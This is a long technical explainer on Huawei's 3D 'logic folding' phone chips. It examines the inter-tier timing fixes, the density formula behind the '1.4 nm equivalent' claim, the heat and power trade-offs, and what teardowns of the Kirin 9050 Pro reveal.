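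In the example, delaying the upper tier's clock by 40 picoseconds makes both ticks arrive at 420 picoseconds. The long path then has 23 picoseconds to spare at 3.1 GHz, and the short path no longer has a hold fault. The chip runs about 5% faster than its previous limit of 2.94 GHz. The example uses invented numbers, so the match with Huawei's figure is a coincidence, but it shows that a gain of this size is plausible when the tiers differ by several per cent.

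A single setting per tier works only if the whole tier is uniformly fast or slow. Variation within a wafer requires more adjustable buffers and more testing. Huawei hasn't said how many buffers it uses, how much its tiers differ or how much the benefit varies from chip to chip. He Tingbo also says wafer variation requires spare circuits, adaptive compensation and new timing checks, so adjusting the clock is unlikely to be enough by itself.

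### Why the CPU is the hardest block

According to He Tingbo's May paper, folding an entire design requires software that treats the stacked dies as one object. The software has to divide the logic cell by cell, place the cells throughout the stack using a single measure of quality, and fix the timing of paths that cross between dies. On those paths, the delay of the vertical connections, the empty zones around TSVs and the differences between wafers all affect one another. She writes that tools for flat chips don't handle this combination adequately, and calls a better toolchain the most important investment of the next decade.

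These gaps affect the CPU's performance core most, because it can't spread its work over more and slower units as an NPU can. The folded NPU has four large cores instead of its predecessor's one large and two small ones, and it matches the old NPU's throughput at a 63% lower clock frequency. Each cycle is therefore 2.7 times as long, so losing a few picoseconds at a crossing hardly matters.

He Tingbo writes that the CPU's performance core has to run near the top of its voltage and frequency range. Designers have usually already sped up the slowest paths in such a core until many take nearly the same time, so moving one group of gates to another tier can help one path but delay several others. They then have to recheck all these paths for every combination of fast and slow tiers.

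He Tingbo describes folding the CPU as "a systemic overhaul, not a quick fix" that needs careful design, advanced software and long verification. She expects most of the work to take another three to five years.

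## What does "equivalent to 1.4 nm" mean?

The phrase refers to the number of transistors that Huawei expects to fit into each square millimetre of a chip's footprint by 2031, not to the size of anything on the chip. TechNode (2026) reports Huawei's target as a density equivalent to "14 Å" (14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres). The number matches the names of two upcoming manufacturing processes, TSMC's A14 and Intel's 14A.

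Those processes won't have transistors 1.4 nanometres apart either. Ahmad and Wagner put the practical minimum spacing between transistors in a row at 48 nanometres, even with EUV. Comparing processes requires a measurable quantity, and Huawei chose transistors per unit of area.

A single measured length isn't enough to compare how densely two processes pack transistors. The lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 Pro are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop processors, which use its 18A process. Yet Ahmad and Wagner calculate that SMIC's process packs logic 38% less densely than 18A can. TechSoda, summarising their teardown, mistook the 10% tighter wire spacing for a 10% higher transistor density.

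### Huawei's density formula

Standard cells sit in rows of equal height. Each transistor in them has a control electrode, which engineers also call a gate, and the distance between neighbouring electrodes is the gate pitch. One electrode runs up the cell and controls two transistors, one of each electrical polarity. A strip of silicon one gate pitch wide and one cell high therefore holds two transistors, which gives the formula in He Tingbo's May paper:

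density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres in the Kirin 9030 Pro. A strip one gate pitch wide and one cell high covers 12,996 square nanometres and holds two transistors, which gives a density of 153.9 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Huawei's figure for the flat chip is 155 MTr/mm².

The formula also reproduces Huawei's older figure of 126 MTr/mm². SMIC's previous process, N+2, had a cell height of 252 nanometres. Its gate pitch was about 63 nanometres, judging by the 9.5% reduction that Ahmad and Wagner report for N+3. Those dimensions give 126.0 MTr/mm².

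Both figures therefore describe what the process allows if transistors fill every strip. Real circuits contain fewer transistors because cells need gaps to isolate them from each other and designers leave room for wiring.

Ahmad and Wagner prefer the Bohr metric, named after an Intel engineer, which averages the densities of two common cells. A NAND gate, whose output is off only when both inputs are on, counts for 60%. A scan flip-flop, which includes extra circuitry for testing, counts for 40%. The NAND gate's four transistors need a width of three gate pitches, including the isolating gap, so it has 1.33 transistors per gate pitch instead of 2. The flip-flop has about 1.68, judging by the densities that Ahmad and Wagner publish. The weighted average is

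0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 1.68 ≈ 1.47

With 1.47 in place of 2, N+3 has a density of 113.4 MTr/mm², and TSMC's N6 has 107.7.

Huawei's formula gives a result about 36% higher for any process. Caixin cites the same objection from Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting, who calculates that the formula inflates density by 35.7% and lowers the folded chip's figure from 238 to 175 MTr/mm².

The higher coefficient would be fine if everyone used it, but it makes Huawei's figures misleading when they are compared with other companies'. At 155 MTr/mm², the Kirin 9030 Pro seems denser than TSMC's 5 nm-class N5, which has about 138 MTr/mm² on the Bohr metric. On that same metric, the SMIC process used to make the Kirin has only 113.

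### From 155 to 238

He Tingbo compares the fold's 53.5% gain in density with the 23% gain over the three years before it. All About Industries quotes her as saying that density rose from 126 to 155 in that time.

But that gain also came in a single step. Huawei's 2023 and 2024 phone chips both used N+2, so density stayed the same until N+3 arrived in 2025. It is fairer to compare the 23% gain from one new process with the 53.5% gain from one fold.

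He Tingbo also writes that a gain as large as the 53.5% from folding "previously required three years of geometric scaling". At Huawei's average rate of improvement from 126 to 155, it would have taken about six years. She may have been thinking of other manufacturers, which improved faster.

The published formula can't give 238 for a chip on the same process, because the gate pitch and cell height haven't changed. An engineer in Nenni's forum thread *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim* calculated that a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 168 nanometres would give 238. Those dimensions would mean a much finer process, but Huawei kept the old one, so the extra transistors must be on the second tier.

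Two full tiers would double the density to about 310 MTr/mm². Huawei's figure of 238 MTr/mm² is 77% of that, the density you would get if the second tier held 54% as many transistors as the first. He Tingbo doesn't explain the difference, but there are several possible reasons.

- Huawei folded only selected paths, so it may have left much of the second tier without dense logic. TSVs also take up some of the space.
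- The second tier may use an older process, as Bùi reports. This can't be the whole explanation if that process is N+2, because a full N+2 tier would bring the total to 155 + 126 = 281.
- Huawei may have calculated the figure from how much its circuits shrank. If a core's footprint falls to 62.5% and it keeps the same number of transistors, its density rises to 155 / 0.625 = 248. An average footprint of 65% across the folded blocks would give 238.

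An engineer in Nenni's thread argues that the reduction in die area would have been a better basis for the formula. It would at least be easy to check, although the whole die shrank by only about 14% because Huawei also added circuits.

The May paper also reports an "area utilization" of 68% for the Kirin design. This normally means the share of the available area that standard cells occupy, with the rest left free for wiring. He Tingbo gives the figure directly after the formula but doesn't specify how to use it, or whether it applies to the flat chip or the folded one.

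The 0.68 factor can't already be part of the 155, since the formula gives almost exactly 155 without it. Multiplying both densities by 0.68 lowers them to 105 and 162 and leaves the gain at 53.5%. Applying the factor only to the folded chip gives 310 × 0.68 = 211, which is too low.

According to Nenni's thread, a slide from the keynote gives utilisation as 60 to 75% and adds a "DTCO factor". DTCO, or design-technology co-optimisation, means adjusting the cells and the manufacturing process to suit each other. Outsiders can't reproduce the 238 without a value for that factor. A transistor count for each chip would settle the question, but the May paper doesn't include one.

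### Two tiers over one footprint

Ahmad and Wagner mainly object that Huawei counts the transistors on both tiers but the area of only one. Foundries normally quote density for a single tier. The Kirin 2026 uses two square millimetres of silicon for every square millimetre of footprint, so by Huawei's formula it has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, compared with 155 million for the flat chip.

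The number of tiers matters more than the choice of coefficient. Caixin compares the folded chip's 238 MTr/mm² with Intel's 18A. On the Bohr metric, the folded chip has 175 MTr/mm² and 18A's densest cells have about 184, so the two are still close. But SMIC's process needs two tiers to come close to one tier of Intel's, and Intel can stack its chips too.

Ahmad and Wagner apply Huawei's counting method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a die made on TSMC's N2 process on top of one made on N3P. They get 460.2 MTr/mm² in 2026, compared with 295 for Huawei's 2031 target. Both numbers use the Bohr coefficient. With Huawei's, they would be about 625 and 400.

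The 460 is a theoretical maximum that assumes dense logic fills both of AMD's dies. In AMD's earlier MI350X, the lower dies contain cache, input/output circuits and the on-chip network. The equivalent maximum for two N+3 tiers is 227, about half of AMD's figure. The research group Epoch AI finds nearly the same ratio between single tiers, with 224 MTr/mm² for N3P and 113 for N+3. Stacking roughly doubles the count for both companies, so the gap between their processes remains.

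### What a smaller footprint is worth

Huawei can reasonably reply that footprint matters in a phone. The circuit board shares the case with the battery and cameras, and a thinned second tier adds only a few hundredths of a millimetre of height. TechSoda suggests the smaller core could free space for batteries. A smaller footprint also shortens the wires, so density over the footprint is relevant to speed.

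Shrinking the processor may save less area on the circuit board than on the chip, because the memory package on top of the processor doesn't shrink with it. The whole stack may take up nearly as much of the board as before.

A finer process also improves the transistors themselves, which can switch at a lower voltage and use less energy per switch. Folding doesn't change the transistors. It doesn't make them cheaper either, because the second tier needs its own processed wafer.

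Ahmad and Wagner's measurements show that Apple's efficiency core delivers 20% more integer performance than the fastest core on Huawei's flat chip while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does 5.4 times as much work per unit of energy. If folding cuts power by the 41% Huawei reports, Huawei's core would draw about 2.7 watts, and Apple's would still do 3.2 times as much work per unit of energy. Some of this difference comes from the design of the cores, so a better process alone wouldn't remove it.

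"Equivalent" is defensible for density per unit of footprint, but not for the other benefits people expect from a new node. Epoch AI expects a stack with the density of a 1.4 nm process would have lower power efficiency, lower yield and higher cost than a flat 1.4 nm chip. In Caixin's report, Zhang Binlei of ZICC calls the architecture an engineering breakthrough but warns against equating it with a true 1.4 nm process.

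### Can Huawei reach 400 by 2031?

The 1.4 nm claim is based on a target of more than 400 MTr/mm². The technology news site Wccftech and Silicon Semiconductor both report from the keynote that Huawei expects to reach it by 2031. The May paper is less definite, since its conclusion gives 2031 but an earlier passage projects a rise in density "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035. TrendForce reports that the July revision also gives the 2026 to 2035 period.

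According to Epoch AI, density rises by about 5% a year after 2026, reaches 292 MTr/mm² in 2030 and then jumps by 37% in one year. Caixin's figure of an 80% improvement by 2029 fits this path if the baseline is the flat chip, since 155 × 1.8 = 279.

| Year | Huawei's figure (MTr/mm²) | On the Bohr metric | Compared with one full N+3 tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 114 | 1.0 times |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 1.5 times |
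| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 1.9 times |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 | 2.6 times |

Two tiers of N+3 can't reach 400, even if Huawei fills them completely. Ahmad and Wagner think the jump requires a third tier, some use of EUV, or much finer patterning with DUV machines. For two possible successors to N+3, they estimate a gate pitch of 54 nanometres and a cell height of 198 nanometres (N+4), and 53 and 170 (N+5). The table below applies Huawei's formula to these dimensions. The last column assumes that Huawei fills the same share of the stack as in the Kirin 2026, where 238 is 77% of the maximum.

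| Stack | Every tier full (MTr/mm²) | 77% full (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Two N+3 tiers | 308 | 238 |
| Two N+4 tiers | 374 | 289 |
| Two N+5 tiers | 444 | 343 |
| Three N+3 tiers | 462 | 357 |
| Three N+4 tiers | 561 | 434 |

The 2030 figure looks attainable. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will stack more of the chip before then, and reaching 292 would mean filling 95% of two N+3 tiers. Alternatively, Huawei could move to N+4 and fill the same share of the stack as it does now, which would give 289.

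Reaching 400 is much harder. Two N+5 tiers would have to be 90% full, and three N+3 tiers 87%. Only a stack of three N+4 tiers would reach the target at today's 77%, and that figure may be optimistic for three tiers because the extra TSVs would displace transistors.

The processes in the table are also uncertain. Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to N+4 to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3, because SMIC would have to use its fourfold patterning on more of the wiring layers. N+5 would need power wiring and transistor contacts on the back of the wafer, which SMIC has not yet put into production. A third tier and a new process could each arrive by 2031, but Huawei probably needs both, or one of them with almost no wasted space. The paper's longer period, up to 2035, is easier to believe.

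If Huawei reaches 400, the comparison with a single tier of a 1.4 nm process is roughly fair. That target is 295 MTr/mm² on the Bohr metric. Epoch AI estimates over 500 for two stacked tiers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16, or more than 250 per tier, so about 295 is plausible for TSMC's next process, A14.

TSMC will probably have been making 1.4 nm chips for some time by Huawei's target date. Quartz (2026) gives 2028 as TSMC's target for mass production, and Epoch AI gives 2029. Nvidia's Feynman processor, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's A16 process. If both of its tiers use that process, it will have over 500 MTr/mm² three years before Huawei's target date.

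## Does stacking make the chip run hotter?

Huawei measured lower power use in the folded chip than in its predecessor at the same performance, so the folded chip produces less heat. At top speed, however, its CPU core appears from the same measurements to produce considerably more heat per square millimetre than the predecessor's. The chip's temperature therefore depends on whether Huawei uses the shorter wires to save power or to increase speed.

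### Why a stack might overheat

Nearly all the electrical energy a chip uses turns into heat. Stacking raises the power density, the power used per unit of footprint, unless each transistor uses less power. By Huawei's count, the Kirin 2026 has 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre, so each one has to use 35% less power on average to keep the power density the same (1/1.535 ≈ 0.65).

The heat also has to get out. According to Yicai's *华为何庭波，再次更新韬定律论文* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the September paper, He Tingbo accepts that heat from the lower tier must pass through the upper one. The layers in between are mostly insulator and thin metal, which conduct heat much less well than silicon. The temperature difference across such a layer is

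ΔT = q · d / k

where q is the power passing through each unit of area, d is the thickness and k is the material's thermal conductivity. Suppose the layers between the tiers are 15 micrometres thick with a conductivity of 2 watts per metre and degree. If 5 watts spread evenly over the whole chip, the difference is only about 0.3 °C. If a busy CPU core on the lower tier puts out 4 watts from 4 square millimetres, it is 7.5 °C. These are round numbers, and they ignore heat that spreads sideways, but they show that small hot areas are a bigger problem than the chip's average.

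Hutcheson writes that engineers have had ideas for stacking logic for about fifty years, but that cost and heat held them back. He lists Huawei's handling of heat among the open questions.

### What determines a chip's power

Whenever a wire's voltage rises, the wire takes charge from the power supply. So do the transistors it drives. The power that this uses is called dynamic power:

P = C · V² · f

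C is the capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The 400-micrometre wire from the earlier examples has a capacitance of 80 femtofarads, so charging it to 1.1 volts takes about 97 femtojoules. Shortening the wire by 29% reduces this to 69 femtojoules, and also lowering the voltage to 0.9 volts reduces it to 46 femtojoules.

Transistors also leak some current when they are off. Yicai reports He Tingbo's estimate that dynamic power makes up about 90% of the total in typical phone workloads, which leaves roughly 10% for leakage.

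Her argument that moving data takes more energy than computing with it depends on capacitance (C). She writes that in advanced processes the wires have more capacitance than the transistors, so shortening the wires saves a lot of energy.

The share of a phone chip's energy used by its wires is less clear. TrendForce and 财联社 report that moving data takes over 80% of the energy in an SoC module. But Shanghai Securities News, in an account of the July paper, gives the same figure for large AI clusters, where data also travels between chips and between racks. Tian Feng, discussing the September paper, also applies it to AI clusters. The press may have applied a data-centre figure to a phone chip, so it is safer to say that the wires use more than half of the chip's energy.

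The table compares Huawei's results for the Kirin 2026 with those for the previous, flat design. The CPU voltages come from the July paper, which reports the same 41% saving. TOPS means trillions of operations per second. A dash means that accounts of the papers give no figure.

| Block | Performance held at | Voltage | Clock frequency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | 29 TOPS | 0.85 → 0.55 V | −63% | −66% |
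| GPU | 61 frames per second | about 0.2 V lower | — | −58% |
| CPU performance core | Same performance | 1.1 → 0.9 V | −9% | −41% |
| DSP | Same work | — | — | −25% |

### Where the NPU's 66% comes from

Most of the NPU's power saving comes from its lower voltage. The NPU still does the same number of operations per second, so a 66% cut in power is also a 66% cut in energy per operation. Dynamic energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.85 V to 0.55 V multiplies the energy by (0.55/0.85)² = 0.42, a cut of about 58%. Shorter wires and all other changes cut the remaining energy by a further 19% (0.34/0.42 = 0.81).

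The lower clock frequency doesn't save any additional power, because the NPU does 2.7 times as many operations in each cycle, which is 2.7 times as long.

This calculation ignores leakage, which could change the 19% a lot. If the old NPU used 100 units of power, about 10 would be leakage. The new one uses 34 units in total. If it still leaks 10 units because it has more transistors, its dynamic power has fallen from 90 units to 24, and the changes other than voltage would account for a 36% reduction.

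The NPU can run at such a low voltage mainly because it has more units running at a slower clock. Gates switch more slowly at lower voltage. By the approximation used earlier to compare mismatched tiers, a gate takes about 1.8 times as long to switch at 0.55 volts as at 0.85. The clock cycle is 2.7 times as long, so signals still have time to arrive, even without shorter wires. A flat NPU with the same number of units could probably have run at a similar voltage.

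Those extra units take up silicon. The NPU's power density fell by 73%, according to TrendForce, while its power fell by 66%. Its footprint must therefore have grown by about 26% (0.34/0.27 = 1.26). If the NPU fills both tiers, it uses about 2.5 times as much silicon as its predecessor. Folding contributes to the power saving by making room for the larger NPU without enlarging the chip. But much of the benefit that Huawei attributes to shorter distances comes from the NPU's larger size.

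The NPU can also use its extra units to work faster. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, it reaches 70 TOPS at 0.7 volts, 141% more than the old NPU. The 66% power cut applies only to the slower setting of 29 TOPS and 0.55 volts.

At 70 TOPS, the energy per operation would be (0.7/0.85)² × 0.81 = 0.55 of the old value. With 2.41 times as many operations per second, the new NPU would use a third more power than the old one did at 29 TOPS. Even with the larger footprint, its power density would be about 5% higher. The new NPU's power density can therefore be 73% below its predecessor's or slightly above it, depending on how many operations it runs per second.

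Shorter wires probably matter more at this faster setting. The lower voltage would make the gates about 20% slower, but the clock would be only about 11% slower than the old NPU's. Shorter paths are a likely reason for the difference.

For the GPU, the split is less certain because the accounts give only the voltage reduction, not the starting voltage. If the GPU went from 0.85 to 0.65 volts, the lower voltage would cut its power by 42%, and other changes would have to cut the remaining power by 28%. If it started at 1.1 volts, the figures would be 33% and 37%. Either way, wires that are 20% shorter could not save enough by themselves to make up the difference. Huawei probably changed the GPU's design as well, perhaps by adding units as it did in the NPU.

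### The CPU core and the 41% claim

The 41% figure still appears both as a cut in power and as an efficiency gain, though He Tingbo dropped the efficiency wording in July. ChinaXiv's summary of the July version still has the old wording. ZeR0 points out that the figure applies to the chip's performance core, so it is wrong under either wording to quote it as the saving for the whole phone chip.

Lower voltage is again the main cause. Going from 1.1 to 0.9 volts cuts the energy for a given task by 33%, since (0.9/1.1)² is 0.67. Dividing the overall factor of 0.59 by 0.67 leaves 0.88, so everything else saves about 12%. Shorter wires could save about that much. If wires hold 60% of the capacitance and become 20% shorter, total capacitance falls by 12%.

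But the core also matches its predecessor's performance at a 9% lower clock frequency, so it must do about 10% more work per cycle. Shorter wires don't change the amount of work per cycle, but faster caches could increase it by reducing the cycles the core spends waiting for data. Improvements to the core unrelated to folding could also increase it.

Extra units help a CPU less than an NPU because more of the CPU's work has to run in sequence. If half of a task can run in parallel, four cores finish it only 1.6 times as fast as one, so they could match the single core with a clock 37.5% slower. If the whole task could run in parallel, their clock could be 75% slower. Amdahl's law describes this limit, and Tian Feng and CTB with Zhou Zhou both use it to explain why the CPU gained less.

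The saving also depends on the test. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that the CPU core's power fell by 23% on Geekbench 6, a widely used benchmark based on everyday tasks such as compressing files and editing photos. They say the 41% figure came from an internal Huawei test. At equal performance, a 41% cut in power means 69% more work per unit of energy, compared with 30% more for a 23% cut.

They don't explain the difference. The new core may do less extra work per cycle on Geekbench, so it would need a higher clock frequency and voltage to match the old one. If changes other than voltage again save 12%, a voltage of about 1.03 volts would give the 23% saving.

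The core is much smaller, so its heat is more concentrated unless its power falls by at least the same proportion. In Huawei's internal test, power fell slightly more than the footprint did, which lowered the power density by 5.6%. On Geekbench, the core would use 0.77 times the power in 0.625 times the footprint, which would raise the power density by 23%.

### A block that shrank too much

A smaller footprint lowers power density only if power falls by a larger percentage. In Huawei's digital signal processor (DSP), which handles continuous data such as sound, power fell by 25% but the footprint fell by 40%. Huawei reports that power per unit of footprint rose by 24%, close to the 25% increase calculated from those rounded figures (0.75/0.60 = 1.25).

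He Tingbo reports that a redesigned DSP for the Kirin 2027 uses 47% less power than the original flat version and has a lower power density. If its footprint stays at 60% of the original, the density would be about 12% lower (0.53/0.60 = 0.88). She takes this as evidence that designers can control power density. That seems right, but the chip on sale in 2026 has the first version of the DSP, from before this redesign.

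CTB with Zhou Zhou sees the differences between blocks as confirmation of He Tingbo's explanation, because the NPU and GPU move the most data and saved the most power. The DSP makes this less convincing because it saved less power than the CPU core, even though Tian Feng groups it with the NPU and GPU as a block that processes data in bulk and is easy to run in parallel.

A better explanation is that Huawei used the space to give the NPU more cores, which allowed a much lower voltage, whereas it made the DSP smaller. The DSP's 25% may therefore be closer to what folding saves without added hardware, but confirming this would require testing the same circuit with and without folding.

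### Keeping hot blocks apart

Huawei also arranged the chip so that its hottest parts don't lie on top of each other. 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026) describes three rules from the September paper. Designers avoided folding high-power circuits, kept high-power subsystems apart and put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily.

For example, suppose two busy blocks each use 1 watt and cover 4 square millimetres. If one sits directly above the other, that spot has to shed 0.5 watts per square millimetre. If each is instead stacked with a cache of the same size that uses 0.1 watts, the figure is 0.275. The chip's total power is the same, but the busy blocks' heat is spread over twice the area.

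The rule against folding high-power circuits can be consistent with He Tingbo's account that the engineers looked for the most power-hungry routes to fold. A long wire can waste a lot of energy without creating a hot spot, because the heat is spread along its length. Designers can also shorten the route between an arithmetic unit and its cache by placing them on different tiers, and only the arithmetic unit gets very hot.

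That would fit Bùi's description of the finished chip, with logic on one tier and mostly caches and input/output circuits on the tier below. The logic would then be closer to the top of the chip, and only modest heat would have to pass through it from below. In a phone, though, the main memory sits on top of the processor, and much of the heat has to pass through or around it.

The need to spread out heat limits how far Huawei can take folding. Wires are shortest when circuits that exchange a lot of data sit directly above one another, but those circuits are often busy at the same time, so stacking them concentrates heat. Moving them apart makes the wires longer. Tian Feng says design software has to calculate heat, voltage and layout together to find a good compromise, and that no supplier has a mature tool for this yet.

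CTB with Zhou Zhou also mentions that two tiers spread the heat through a larger volume. This is true but doesn't help much, because heat leaves through the chip's surfaces, and a second tier adds some thickness but no area at the top or bottom.

### When the gain goes into speed

He Tingbo acknowledges that τ scaling reduces delay, not energy, and that a chip may use more power if its designer uses all the saved time to raise the frequency. Huawei's figures for the CPU core make it possible to estimate the increase.

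In the equal-performance test, power fell to 0.59 of its old value, with the lower voltage contributing a factor of 0.67 and the lower clock frequency 0.91. The capacitance that charges in each cycle must therefore have fallen by only about 3%, to 0.59/(0.67 × 0.91) = 0.97 of its old value. Huawei's top frequency of 3.1 GHz needs 1.1 volts, the same voltage as before, so only the drop in capacitance offsets the clock being 1.127 times as fast. The core would use 0.97 × 1.127 = 1.09 times as much power as its predecessor.

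This would raise the power density by about 75% in a footprint 37.5% smaller. The core would do about 24% more work, so it would use roughly 12% less energy per task. The estimate ignores leakage and assumes that all the published figures describe the same core. But it is so far from Huawei's 5.6% reduction that the core is very likely to run hotter at full speed than the old one, unless the phone cools it better.

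Huawei used some of the gain for speed in the finished product. Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026) cites a People's Daily report that the Kirin 9050 Pro performs 42% better than the Kirin 9030 Pro. To do 42% more work with the same power, a chip has to use 30% less energy per task (1/1.42 = 0.70). The CPU core's 23% saving on Geekbench would not be enough, and that saving was for a core running no faster than the old one.

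The temperature of the whole phone limits how long the chip can run at high power. The chip heats up within a fraction of a second, but the rest of the phone takes minutes. An ordinary phone has about 240 square centimetres of surface, counting front and back, and sheds roughly 0.24 watts for every °C above room temperature. A steady 5 watts would make it about 21 °C warmer than the room, which is uncomfortable to hold. The phone normally slows the processor down before it gets that warm.

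Over a long gaming session, total power therefore matters more than power density. Huawei's result of 58% less GPU power at a fixed 61 frames per second means a cooler phone for as long as the game lasts. It doesn't show what frame rate the phone can sustain without a cap.

The test conditions may also make the savings look larger than they are in use. Huawei made the July comparison at 25 °C, but a busy phone chip often runs at 70 °C or more, and transistors leak more current when they are hot. If leakage doubles every 20 °C, it is about five times higher at 70 °C than at 25 °C. The extra leakage is greater in a chip with more transistors.

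When the phone is doing very little, both chips can already run at a low voltage. The new chip then can't save much power by lowering the voltage further, so the CPU core's advantage might shrink towards the 12% that doesn't depend on voltage.

Temperature readings taken inside both chips under the same load would test the heat objection more directly than power figures do. According to ChinaXiv's summary, the September paper includes temperature measurements at equal performance, but the accounts by Yicai and TrendForce don't give any. Tian Feng wants phone makers and independent laboratories to agree on standard tests for power density and junction temperature, the temperature at the transistors. He argues that total power and the process name no longer show whether a chip is thermally safe.

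Future chips will make the choice between speed and power harder. He Tingbo writes that "time margin is the means; energy is the prize", but Huawei also plans to raise the CPU clock to 4 GHz by 2029, and CTB with Zhou Zhou report that it eventually aims for more than 5 GHz. Going from 3.1 to 4 GHz at the same voltage increases dynamic power by 29%. To offset that, Huawei would have to reduce the capacitance that charges in each cycle by more than a fifth. The first fold appears to have reduced it by only about 3%.

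## What did teardowns find in the first chip?

Outsiders who opened the Kirin 9050 Pro found two stacked dies joined by copper bonds, as Huawei had described. But one die holds mostly computing logic and the other mostly memory, so it is unclear how much of the logic Huawei has folded.

Kurnal Insights, a semiconductor analysis firm, published photographs of both dies on 30 September 2026. IT之家 reports that each measures 11.13 × 10.84 millimetres, or about 120.65 square millimetres. The equal sizes are consistent with Huawei's use of wafer-to-wafer bonding. Together the dies contain about 241 square millimetres of silicon, 72% more than the Kirin 9030 Pro, so Huawei had much more silicon to work with as well as shorter wires.

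The Chinese hardware review channel Geekerwan followed with a teardown, which Bùi described on 3 October. A laboratory sliced the chip open, and Geekerwan rebuilt its interior as a 3D model. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs, which run from the package through the lower die to the upper one. At Huawei's stated failure and repair rates, fewer than one in a hundred chips with that many TSVs would be left with a fault. This count fits Huawei's reported yield much better than a million TSVs would.

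Geekerwan also found that the keep-out zones around the TSVs take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area, or roughly 120 square micrometres per TSV. Under the limits He Tingbo published in May, each TSV and its keep-out zone would need at most 16 square micrometres, which would add up to about 1% of the die. The TSVs in the finished chip may be wider than those in the paper, or Huawei may leave generous margins around clusters of them.

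### What a die photograph can show

Analysts usually photograph a die by stripping away the wiring until an optical microscope can show the circuits underneath. Memory is easy to recognise because its cells form repeating rectangles. In photographs of the Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner could count the 128-kilobyte arrays in the system cache, each about 0.2 millimetres on a side. Logic looks like irregular texture, so analysts identify its blocks by position, repetition and comparison with earlier chips. Kurnal (2025) measured the CPU cluster of another phone chip this way in *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* and estimated that the whole chip has 27 billion transistors.

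Individual gates are too small to see with an optical microscope, which can separate details down to about 250 nanometres. A NAND gate on SMIC's N+3 process is about 171 nanometres wide and 228 nanometres high. Optical photographs therefore can't show which gates belong to a critical path, and a transistor count has to rely on an assumed density for each area. The photographs also can't show which of the 50 million bonds carry signals.

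Electron microscopes can resolve single transistors, but only in a tiny area at a time. The narrowest cross-sections that Ahmad and Wagner published are 321 nanometres wide. Even at this scale, they mistook one part of the Kirin 9030 Pro for an unusual kind of GPU logic, until an X-ray analysis of the materials showed that they had cut through the memory beside the GPU.

### Folded logic or stacked cache?

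In the teardown photographs, the chip looks more like AMD's stacked cache, with a layer of memory under a layer of logic, than like the design in He Tingbo's papers. Those papers describe critical paths whose gates lie on both tiers. Ahmad and Wagner, writing before the chip went on sale, also expected Huawei to split single blocks of logic between the tiers.

The two descriptions are compatible if the folded path is the one between a processor core and its cache. Bùi reports that most of the CPU performance core's execution units, which carry out calculations, are on the upper die. The core's two closest caches, L1 and L2, are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. To fetch a number, one of these units sends an address down to the cache's decoder, and the number travels back up. The path therefore has gates on both dies, even though the arithmetic circuits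 are on only one.

Huawei uses the same example. 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reports an October briefing by Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products. Xu said that a typical critical path runs between the CPU core and its L1 and L2 caches, and that folding lets Huawei place that path's circuits across both tiers.

Moving caches could also explain most of the core's smaller footprint. Ahmad and Wagner report that the performance core shrank by 7.6% between the 2024 and 2025 chips, or by 21% without its L2 cache. Over the same period, the arrays in that cache grew from 0.55 to 0.91 square millimetres. These figures imply that the L2 cache makes up about 28% of the 2025 core, so moving it to the other die would shrink the core's footprint by that much. To reach the 37.5% that Huawei reports, the L1 caches and other small memories would have to account for another ten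 percentage points. That is plausible, so Huawei could have achieved the whole reduction without folding any arithmetic logic.

Other evidence suggests that the circuits are split more finely than a cache placed under a processor. Bùi writes that every major block spans both dies, including the GPU, the NPU, the modem and the image signal processor, which handles camera data. Stacking only the caches would also need far fewer signal connections than Huawei reports. In the Kirin 9030 Pro, the performance core's L2 cache, the shared L3 cache and the system cache contain 352 arrays in total. At 300 separate connections per array for data, addresses and control signals, they would need about 106,000. Huawei says the new chip has over five million, nearly fifty times as many. Memories in the other blocks would account for some of these, and Huawei may use several bonds per signal, but the gap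 is large.

The lower die also seems to have room for much more than large caches. The arrays in those three caches would cover about 11 square millimetres, or 9% of the die, if made on SMIC's older N+2 process. Even if Huawei doubled their capacity and used another 8% of the die for TSVs, about three quarters would remain. Input/output circuits and smaller memories must fill some of it. The rest could contain logic, capacitors that steady the power supply, or nothing useful. A photograph may make the die look more like pure memory than it is, because memory is the easiest part to recognise.

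Huawei most likely split each major block mainly along the boundary between logic and memory. That would shorten critical paths and fit He Tingbo's statement that the first chip folds only selected ones. Huawei may also have spread groups of logic gates across both tiers, but no outsider has shown this. To find out, a laboratory would have to remove the lower die's layers one at a time and check whether its logic gates connect directly to gates above them. According to 雷峰网, Huawei plans to fold more modules in later chips.

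### Did Huawei use an older process for the cache die?

Li reports Huawei's claim that density rose by 55% "at the same process node". An unconfirmed claim that the cache die uses N+2 instead of N+3 would contradict this. IT之家 traces that claim to a user on X who analysed the photographs.

A photograph can provide indirect evidence. Ahmad and Wagner found that a 128-kilobyte array in the system cache covers 0.0477 square millimetres on N+2 and 0.0392 on N+3, a difference easily measured with an optical microscope. But designers can also enlarge an array by adding circuits around its cells. On N+2, an L3 array of the same capacity covers 0.0513 square millimetres.

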